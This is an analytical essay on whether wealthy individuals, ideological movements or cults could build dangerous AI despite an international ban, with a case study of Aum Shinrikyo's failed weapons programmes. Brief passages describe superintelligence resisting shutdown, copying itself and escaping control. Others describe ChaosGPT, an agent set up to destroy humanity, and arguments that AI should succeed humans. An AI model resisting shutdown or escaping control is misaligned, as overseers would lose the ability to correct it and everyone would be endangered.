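# Wealthy individuals and fringe groups as would-be builders of dangerous AI

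## Who are the would-be builders, and what would they have to build?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers think that later versions could kill a large part of humanity, and a few of them have drafted international agreements to stop development before systems become that dangerous. Such an agreement would bind governments and the companies they regulate, but it is less clear whether it would stop a billionaire, an ideological movement or a cult that wanted to build the banned systems anyway.

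This worry predates the present AI industry. *Unethical Research* (2016), an early paper on deliberately harmful AI, listed people who might want to create it, including militaries, corporations, criminals, "villains" bent on taking over the world, and doomsday cults. The list covers people with a motive, but whether any of them could build such an AI depends on what the work involves.

### How a frontier model is made

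A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model without its maker's help. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the biggest freely available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

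The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than a hundred independent experts, divides AI development into stages. First, developers collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network to build general ability, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further training on chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, which takes less computing but a lot of skilled labour. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it act on a computer, and deploy it to users or keep it for themselves.

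AI developers spend most of their computing budget on finding out what to run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and models that nobody released. An outsider starting from nothing would have to pay for that work too. An outsider who can learn from published work which ideas succeed might skip part of it, but the evidence for this saving is thin. MiniMax spent a clearly larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai did not, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

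A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that speed at 989 trillion operations a second, and the size of DeepSeek-R1's training run at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 128 years to do that much computation, and ten thousand would need under five days. Training commonly gets only 15 to 35% of a chip's rated speed, so in practice ten thousand would need roughly two weeks to a month.

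Running a trained model, called inference, is far cheaper than training one. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. This gap matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A person who gets suitable weights can skip nearly everything described above. The makers of these models cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models on private machines where nobody else sees what they do.

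### What counts as dangerous AI

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours halting frontier development, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

1. It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
2. It can substantially help to develop a system that could.
3. Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm directly.
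4. Someone could modify it so that it helps to develop a system that could.

This test is deliberately broad. A model that can automate AI research meets it even if the model itself hurts no one, because its owner could use inference alone to find better methods and then build something more dangerous. A model that refuses every harmful request also meets it if its owner can train the refusals away. Dangerous AI in this sense is easier to build than the AI in disaster scenarios, and a would-be builder does not have to get from nothing to the latter in one attempt.

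Nobody can yet apply the test with much confidence. Barnett concedes that developers cannot predict what a system will be able to do before they train it, or measure whether a given system could set off the development of a catastrophic one. His plan still lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that these fall below the test's threshold. If that assumption is wrong, or stops being true before governments act, a would-be builder has much less left to build.

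Two different disasters fit the definition. In one, the builder uses the system as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. In the other, the system pursues goals its builder did not choose, and the builder cannot stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists these as separate risks, misuse and loss of control. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, illustrates the distinction by comparing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, with a nuclear weapon. Unlike the weapon, which is an instrument, superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down.

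Other writers sort the cases by what the builder intended. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, separated systems that become dangerous "on purpose" from those that do so by mistake. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from earlier classifications, builds on his scheme to sort risks by cause. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself. They count the outcome as intentional even if a group set out to kill only some people and ended up killing nearly everyone.

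Yampolskiy thought deliberately malevolent AI was the most dangerous kind, because a malicious designer can include every fault that a careless one might leave in. That ranking looks doubtful for superintelligence, because a system beyond anyone's control could be just as lethal whatever its builder intended. The list of dangerous builders should therefore include well-meaning billionaires who wrongly trust their own safety methods, as well as cults that want the world to end.

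A builder's intention does change what they have to do, though. Someone who wants a weapon has to make the system obey, and may then need a laboratory or some other physical means of doing harm. Someone who wrongly expects to stay in control, or who would welcome the system's escape, can skip the work of controlling it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the parties would not have to establish motive, because they would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the agreed limits aims at superintelligence.

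### Three kinds of builder, five needs

A would-be builder is a wealthy individual, movement or cult, outside governments and the established laboratories, that tries to obtain dangerous AI. Each would need money, chips, people with the right skills, and time, as well as secrecy if the law forbids the work.

A billionaire's most obvious advantages are money and the ability to act through legal companies that lease land, order chips and hire engineers on ordinary contracts. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, shows what a company under one man's direction can build openly. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, SpaceX has expanded its data centres so quickly that it now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX is an established developer and so falls outside the definition, but it also shows why a billionaire would struggle to keep such a project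 secret. Its data centres are publicly known, and lenders, suppliers, journalists and a large staff all see parts of the business. Most of the staff work for a salary and have no reason to risk prison for the owner.

Members of an ideological movement share a belief that most of society rejects, and some may be capable programmers or even employees of AI companies. But they have no common employer, so nobody can order a volunteer in another country to spend two years cleaning data. Donations seldom reach the scale that frontier training demands. The movement also has to recruit, which means telling strangers about its goals.

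A cult's leader can demand members' labour, property and silence, and a group that already lives apart from its neighbours can more easily hide what it does. But a cult lacks experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a cult would have to convert some of them or teach its own members. The main precedent for such an attempt is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed with chemical weapons in the 1990s.

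| Need | Billionaire | Ideological movement | Cult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Ample | Donations, usually small | Members' property and businesses; seldom near frontier cost |
| Chips | Can buy or rent at scale while this is legal | Rented time, or machines that members own | Modest purchases, perhaps through front companies |
| People | Can hire experts, who can also quit or inform | Some skilled volunteers, hard to direct | Obedient members, few experts |
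| Time | Fast while the work is legal | Patient, but slow without full-time staff | Patient, unless the leader sets a deadline or the police arrive |
| Secrecy | Poor | Poor while it recruits; better in small cells | Good until a member defects |

Real cases could mix these types. None of the three is strong in every row, but a billionaire who joined a cult, or who quietly financed the most capable members of a movement, would fill several of the gaps at once. That combination deserves more concern than any of the three alone.

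### Before and after a ban

Most of this work is currently legal, so a billionaire can found a company to do it and announce it publicly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on evidence published before December 2025, found that AI risk management remained "largely voluntary", though a small number of regulatory regimes were starting to turn some practices into legal duties. Yampolskiy complained in 2015 that very little could be done about malevolent AI until making it on purpose became a crime. In 2026 an opinion piece in Fortune was still arguing that prosecution of people who build AI that could go rogue "should be on the table".

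A restraint agreement, meaning a proposed international agreement to ban or limit the training of more capable AI, would change that. None is in force, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP (the training threshold), monitors large groups of chips, and bans research that would let smaller runs achieve the same results. They hold the agreement to a stricter standard than the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has lived with that result, but they write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If the system escaped control, the people who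 had kept the rules would die with those who broke them, and if it stayed under control, its owner might have overwhelming power over everyone else. Even a lesser breach would be hard to undo because, as Barnett points out, no method exists for proving that every copy of a trained model has been deleted.

How much one defector matters in this argument depends on the premise that a superintelligence would escape control or give its owner decisive power. A reader who doubts that premise will see a cult's success in building one as a grave but survivable case of proliferation. A defector who built only a model that speeds up AI research would not yet have defeated the agreement, but would have made it much harder to police, because governments would then have to watch the small clusters that run models as well as the large ones that train them.

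The ban would also change who is left to do the work. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that penalties could include prison, that investors would withdraw, and that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. The threat of prison would presumably deter engineers who came for the salary more than people who believe they are serving a cause, so a ban should hurt a billionaire's recruitment more than a cult's.

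Scher has three threat actors in mind:

- **Covert state projects**, highly competent at security, perhaps with secret data centres that inspectors do not know exist.
- **Established organisations** such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which are very good at AI development, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding.
- **Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources**, who may act from ideology. He expects them to advance slowly and through many people's contributions, or else through some wholly new approach to AI, "if at all".

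That last phrase is a fairly low estimate of the lone believer's abilities, and the accompanying evidence is mixed. About half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and checking them takes more chips, which are easier to notice. According to an essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could eventually put superintelligence within reach of terrorists and other non-state groups.

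Scher's list does not name billionaires or cults. A billionaire with a laboratory would count among the established organisations, which are assumed to obey the law, until he decided to defy it. Inspectors would already know where to find him. A cult would have resources closer to those of the rogue researchers but would hide its work more like a secret state project, so the authorities would first have to discover that it was trying to build dangerous AI.

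## Why would anyone build it against the world's wishes?

A billionaire or cult that defied a worldwide ban would risk prison and, if the ban's supporters are right about the danger, everyone's death, including their own. Someone might still do it for any of four reasons. They may not believe in the danger. They may believe in it but trust their own group to build the system safely, or feel they must build it before somebody worse does. They may think AI ought to succeed humanity. Or they may want to cause destruction. Only the last reason involves an intention to do harm, so a government that looked only for people who intend harm would miss the rest.

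### Doubting the danger

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that "the introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story as an example of how one person's bad guess can decide the outcome for everyone.

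A would-be builder could make the same kind of mistake about AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or that it would stay obedient, will see a ban as an error that holds back medicine and wealth.

Supporters of a ban tend to think they only need to worry about people who would build superintelligence for wealth and power because they underestimate the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument about governments. Leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them and their children would have no reason to build it, and would want to help enforce the ban. On this view, a country would defect only if its leaders saw, say, a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The supplement treats those odds as badly wrong, but concedes that some leaders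 may believe them.

This is an opponent's account of what defectors think, and it fits states better than private builders. A campaign might persuade the heads of a few major governments, but it could hardly persuade every billionaire and every capable programmer. The threat of extinction does not deter people who think it is imaginary. For leaders who remain unconvinced, the supplement proposes deterrence by an alliance of major powers that would make clear it was ready to use force. A private builder should be easier to deter this way than a nuclear-armed state, provided the authorities know what the builder is doing.

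### Trusting only oneself

Other builders might go ahead precisely because they accept that the technology is dangerous. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb, confided in colleagues, and so started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat.

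Most of his colleagues stayed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom notes that many of the project's scientists had justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb, yet carried on after Germany's defeat. He also imagines that calculations had shown a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. He thinks the project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait.

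If he is right, accepting the danger will not always stop someone from building it, and much depends on how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks everyone would almost certainly die has nothing to gain from being first. A 5% or 10% risk may look tolerable to a person who thinks a rival will otherwise run the same risk with less care. An effective restraint agreement would remove the rival, but a builder could reason the same way if he only suspected that a rival existed. Scher expects that some states might run covert projects, and a billionaire who believed one was under way could persuade himself to start his own.

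Builders may also be too confident in their own safety work. Physicists checked whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, another group of American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, and certainly between 4 and 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. These were well-funded, government-backed experts. A small group working in secret would have fewer people to find such an error, and some of those people might be afraid to point it out.

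### Wanting AI to take over

Some people think it would be good, or at least not a tragedy, if machines replaced humans. Hugo de Garis, then a computer scientist working on an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, predicted in *The Artilect War* that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines with godlike intelligence. "Terrans" would oppose the machines, "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects themselves.

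The Cosmists are a future movement that de Garis predicts, not an organisation he belonged to. He expects them to argue that human concerns look trivial beside a universe billions of years old with a trillion trillion stars, and that building a higher form of being would be the next step in evolution and would satisfy the religious impulses of people who reject traditional religion. They would also argue that curiosity, commercial profit and military rivalry make the outcome inevitable in any case. De Garis thinks the Terrans would try to exterminate the Cosmists before the machines arrived, and that the resulting war would kill billions.

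At the end of his talks he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He reports that the votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, and that most people, himself included, felt torn. The audiences had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and raising a hand committed them to nothing. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that only a few cranks sympathize with this view.

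Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has made the best-known recent case for succession. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
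3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He thinks people should be proud of it, because the universe would be moving from an age of replication, in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, to an age of design. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change. In *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace succession "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", and to avoid centralised control based on fear. He objects to controlling AI partly on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that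 some of them might be more like citizens than tools.

A restraint agreement would contradict Sutton's first step, because governments would have agreed on how to run one part of the world. If the agreement held, his conclusion would no longer follow. His view also doesn't support breaking the agreement in secret. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and a hidden project to create humanity's successor would impose change on everyone.

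Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm called Emerj, asks which machines would deserve to take over. *Joscha Bach*, his page for an interview with the AI researcher of that name, describes his "worthy successor" series as a search for posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Another of his pages, *Richard Ngo*, discusses how "we should define and create" one. He accepts some regulation, and TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports his view that there should be the right amount of it. His followers also have a reason to wait, because a rushed and secret project would be a poor way to find out whether a machine was worthy.

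The engineer Anthony Levandowski made hundreds of millions of dollars from self-driving vehicles, according to Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. In 2015, while working at Google, he founded a church called Way of the Future. Its mission, quoted in The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The church also hoped for a peaceful transfer of power from humans to machines.

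Anthony Levandowski's AI church combined private wealth and shared belief, which looks like the most worrying combination on paper, but little came of it. Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reported that the church had formally dissolved at the end of 2020. By then US prosecutors had pursued Levandowski for theft of trade secrets, and President Trump later pardoned him. He revived the church in 2023, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) put its reported following at a "couple thousand". CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI might guide people "in a way that normally you would call God", and reports that he wanted to give more people a say in how it is used. None of these accounts describes the church training a model.

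Nothing in these writers' published statements suggests that they would break a ban, but their ideas could reach someone who would. A believer in succession may not mind losing control of the system, or even dying, if the machine that survives seems valuable enough. The warning that superintelligence would replace humanity could attract such a person, though it should stop almost anyone else.

### Wanting to destroy

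In *Agential Risks* (2016), Émile Torres complained that researchers had studied the technologies that could end civilisation but neglected the people who might use them. Torres asked who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. To want human extinction, a person must be both suicidal and "omnicidal", meaning they want everyone else to die too. Others might want to cripple civilisation permanently without killing everyone. Torres sorted the candidates into five types.

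| Type | Example | Would they want extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A machine that needs the atoms in human bodies for something else | It might cause it as a side effect |
| Idiosyncratic actors | The two students who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 | Plausibly, in Torres's judgement |
| Ecoterrorists | James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children | Lee probably would have; others want only the end of industrial society |
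| Religious terrorists | Islamic State; Aum Shinrikyo, which saw its attack as a step towards Armageddon | Not so far, since they expect the faithful to survive or triumph |
| Rogue states | North Korea | Unlikely, because rulers want something left to rule |

Most political terrorists would not want human extinction, because a nationalist or a Marxist needs a surviving population to govern. A second article by Torres, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), adds a type that acts out of compassion, the negative utilitarian, who holds that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. Most people drawn to the theory presumably try to avoid that conclusion, but someone who accepted it could want extinction without hating anybody.

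Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. The term is part of his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, some invention will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

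Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but with billions able to do it, hundreds of cities might be destroyed. An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could produce a germ that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

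Uncontrolled superintelligence would resemble the germ in that a single success could be enough, but it is much harder to make. The few people able to attempt it are far from a random sample of humanity, and they have spent years acquiring money or skills that a destructive person might struggle to acquire. Bostrom's argument will apply fully to AI only if the work becomes much cheaper and simpler.

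### One out of a hundred

The more people who can act, the less unusual any one of them has to be for someone to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and they describe it for cases in which everybody means well. Several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm. If it would do harm, most of them will see that, but the most optimistic person goes ahead and everyone has to live with the result. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

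In the mathematical version, each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial. Nobody is selfish or biased towards action. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the true harm equals one standard deviation. A single decision-maker then has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four decision-makers and about 97% with twenty.

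Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all four kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Publishing a design is much easier than building a bomb or training a frontier model, but a few outsiders had overridden a decision that every government concerned agreed on.

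The same formula applies to any motive. If 100 actors could build dangerous AI and each had an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Torres uses similar arithmetic for accidents. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of accidentally pressing a doomsday button, the chance of disaster within a decade would be about 99%. With 100 actors and the same 1% chance per decade, the risk would reach 99% after fifty years.

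Nobody has measured the 1%, and the answer changes enormously with both numbers:

| Chance that each actor goes ahead | 5 capable actors | 100 capable actors | 1,000 capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% |

An actor who goes ahead might still fail. If only one attempt in twenty worked, the chance of at least one success among the 100 actors would fall from 63% to about 5%.

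The independence assumption is doubtful too. Would-be builders read the same research, face the same police and watch one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ban comes to seem unenforceable. If it does, each of the 100 actors has a 10% chance of going ahead; otherwise, none of them does. Each actor's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that anyone goes ahead drops from 63% to about 10%. If the ban did seem unenforceable, however, about ten actors would go ahead, and the authorities would have to catch them all. One builder's attempt could also provoke others who are afraid of coming second, while an early and well-publicised arrest could deter them.

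The number of actors capable of building dangerous AI depends on money, chips and skills. It seems plausible that, outside states and established laboratories, the number currently able to train a frontier model from scratch is closer to 5 than to 1,000. That number would grow if the cost fell or if someone could start from an existing model.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that well-meaning people can avoid the unilateralist's curse by following a "principle of conformity" and restraining themselves. Someone who finds that they alone favour an action should treat that as evidence that they are mistaken. In one version of the model, people act only if their estimate of the benefit exceeds a threshold, and the best threshold rises from 0.54 standard deviations with two people to 1 with four. Well-meaning people could also defer to a majority vote or to existing laws. Under a restraint agreement,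 every would-be builder would know clearly what most others had decided, so a conscientious one would have good reason to stop. The principle would not restrain someone who wants destruction or does not care what others think.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on this point. The reply has some force for most science and politics, but less for superintelligence, because the world could survive the mistakes of past dissidents, and their record cannot show how often a gamble with everyone's life would turn out well.

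### How rare are people who want everyone dead?

There is little evidence for a large apocalyptic residual. Torres found no notable group that had sought to kill both itself and everyone else. The Heaven's Gate cult, 39 of whose members killed themselves in 1997, expected to board an alien spacecraft and did not try to harm outsiders. Aum Shinrikyo turned to mass murder, but taught that its own members could survive the coming war. A builder who accepted that superintelligence would kill everyone would expect to die with their family and followers, and very few violent movements have wanted that.

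Torres also argues that destructive people choose weapons to suit their aims. Ted Kaczynski, the American who sent mail bombs in a campaign against industrial society, wanted civilisation to collapse but did not want humans to go extinct. Torres would expect people like him to prefer a pathogen to something that consumes the whole biosphere. An enemy of technology would also have to compromise their principles to run a data centre. Even a negative utilitarian might hesitate, since a superintelligence could create new minds that suffer.

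This argument weakens if the group wants AI as a weapon it can control. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) divides dangerous agents by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a global war, or cause human extinction. Only the last goal requires the attackers to die too. A cult that hoped to inherit the earth after a plague could want a model that helps design the pathogen.

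The philosopher and astronomer Milan Ćirković has proposed shrinking the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. That might help with cults, but it would do little about a billionaire who thinks the danger is exaggerated or trusts his own engineers more than anyone else's. Torres believes that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so deliberately. Nobody has counted either group, but people like Austin and Rotblat are much easier to imagine among today's technology investors than a second Aum.

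No apocalyptic or violent group has been publicly documented trying to train advanced AI. The closest case is ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user set up in 2023 with the explicit goal of destroying humanity. It ran in a loop on a model that OpenAI had already trained, and it made some web searches and hostile social media posts.

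## What did money and zeal buy Aum Shinrikyo?

Between 1990 and 1995, Aum Shinrikyo tried to make weapons of mass destruction. It produced biological weapons that harmed nobody and nerve agents that killed about twenty people. Although growing bacteria is very different from training a neural network, Aum's record gives some idea of how much a group with money, obedient members and several trained scientists can achieve when it has to work in secret.

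Much of the evidence comes from prisoners. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told VICE that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 people were debating whether terrorists could build such weapons, when one group had already tried. In 2008 he began interviewing former leaders of the cult in Tokyo, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) combines these interviews with letters from the prisoners. This evidence has weaknesses. Prison rules limited each interview to an hour and forbade recordings, the head of the biological programme refused to talk, and the others were recalling events from up to twenty years earlier. The 2012 edition also withdrew a finding from the 2011 edition that the cult's factory had made a little nerve agent.

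### A rich cult with a few scientists

Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist with very poor sight, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Three years later he was calling himself Shoko Asahara and his group Aum Shinrikyo. At first he taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse. Later, as Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it on. (Philipp Bleek, a terrorism researcher, worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so the two accounts are not fully independent.)

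Bleek puts the membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a worldwide total of 40,000 to 60,000, most of them in Russia. The workforce was much smaller. In 1995 Asahara spoke of 1,700 monks and nuns, who had given the cult everything they owned and broken with their families. Only the inner circle knew what the weapons programmes were for, and about a dozen people carried out the attacks.

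The Japanese government estimated Aum's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. The money came from members' houses and savings, and from computer shops, noodle restaurants and a telephone dating club. The cult also charged $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brainwaves to Asahara's, and one community apparently paid it $9.2 million to leave. Those assets included land, buildings, a helicopter and gold, so Asahara could not simply spend the full amount on weapons. Japanese newspapers reported that the cult had paid foreign companies over $400 million in three years, but about $300 million of that went to one Taiwanese firm for computers and parts, presumably stock for its shops.

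The weapons cost much less than that. The most expensive item was a chemical factory, which the United Nations later valued at about $30 million including its contents, or 3% of the estimated assets. Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum was never short of funds for the weapons. Aum also had little trouble buying equipment, because it owned companies with ordinary reasons to want it. The chemist Masami Tsuchiya said he ordered his first apparatus openly through the cult's businesses because he thought the work was legal. But Aum looked for ways to get microbes without buying them from a laboratory, which might remember the customer.

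Four members matter most to the story:

| Member | Training | Role in the cult |
|---|---|---|
| Hideo Murai | Physics at Osaka University, where he studied X-rays from objects in space; research department of Kobe Steel | Head of science and technology |
| Seiichi Endo | Degree from an agricultural and veterinary university; graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University, which he left unfinished | Head of the biological programme |
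| Masami Tsuchiya | Master's degree in chemistry from the University of Tsukuba | Maker of the nerve agents |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medical degree; about a year as a junior doctor | Asahara's physician, who helped with both programmes |

The four were well qualified for members of a cult, and the Senate staff wrote of Japan's "best and brightest". But none of them had made a weapon or run a factory. Endo knew about viruses, while the programme he led used bacteria. Tsuchiya was the only one whose training closely matched his job, though the cult had not gone looking for a chemist to make nerve agents. He came to a yoga session with a friend in 1989 and had what he took for an out-of-body experience while looking at a photograph of Asahara. He became a monk two years later, after escaping from his parents, who had locked him in their house.

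### How the killing began

Aum's leaders had killed several people before they made any weapons. In September 1988 a member accidentally drowned during religious training. Asahara was applying for Aum's legal recognition as a religion and feared the publicity, so his senior followers agreed to burn the body. A friend of the dead man had seen what happened, and when he later tried to leave, five of the leaders strangled him. In November 1989 a group that included Murai and Nakagawa murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

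One of the men who strangled the friend later told the court that people went along with this because Asahara always gave a crime to several of them at once, and each assumed that somebody else would object if it was wrong. Nakagawa did become depressed after the Sakamoto murders. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Twenty years later Nakagawa told Danzig's team that the month had built up his trust in Asahara, and that no later act of violence had troubled him.

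In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament. They spent about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. He told his followers that a secret international conspiracy had caused the defeat, and concluded that ordinary people were not worth saving. Aum began its biological programme that spring.

### Hundreds of tonnes of nothing

While planning the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had asked what the strongest poison was, and Murai suggested botulinum toxin, which a soil bacterium produces. After the election, Asahara ordered Endo and others to get some. Endo searched for the bacterium in the wild. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult then brewed 450 tonnes of liquid, nearly all of it the broth in which the bacteria were supposed to grow.

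Between March and July 1990, members sprayed this liquid from trucks 20 to 40 times. Their targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the cult noticed. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. The failure did the cult no harm. Asahara had told his followers they could escape a coming disaster by attending a seminar on a southern island. About 1,000 people came, and many took vows there as monks and nuns.

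That October the police arrested three leaders over an illegal land purchase in the village of Namino. The police did not know that Murai had been building a chemical weapons workshop on the land. The leaders assumed a full search would follow, so the cult dismantled the workshop and also removed every trace of the biological work. Endo did not resume that work until 1992, this time with anthrax.

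The anthrax programme is harder to explain, because the cult used a vaccine strain too weak to cause the disease. Nakagawa and Fumihiro Joyu, the cult's spokesman, told Danzig's team that everyone involved knew it was a vaccine strain, but that they believed Endo when he said he had made it lethal by "genetic engineering". Joyu remembered looking down a microscope at what Endo told him was the proof. Outsiders have suggested other explanations: that somebody ordered the wrong item, that a member sabotaged the project, or that the cult only meant to rehearse.

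In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed tonnes of the liquid from a building it owned in a residential part of Tokyo. The sprayer broke repeatedly, and one member recalled that it spouted like a whale. About 100 residents complained about the smell. Some birds and pets reportedly died, though nobody knows whether the spray killed them. The cult moved the work to the countryside and made another 10 to 20 attempts from trucks. Genetic analysis of surviving samples later showed that the bacteria were still the harmless vaccine strain.

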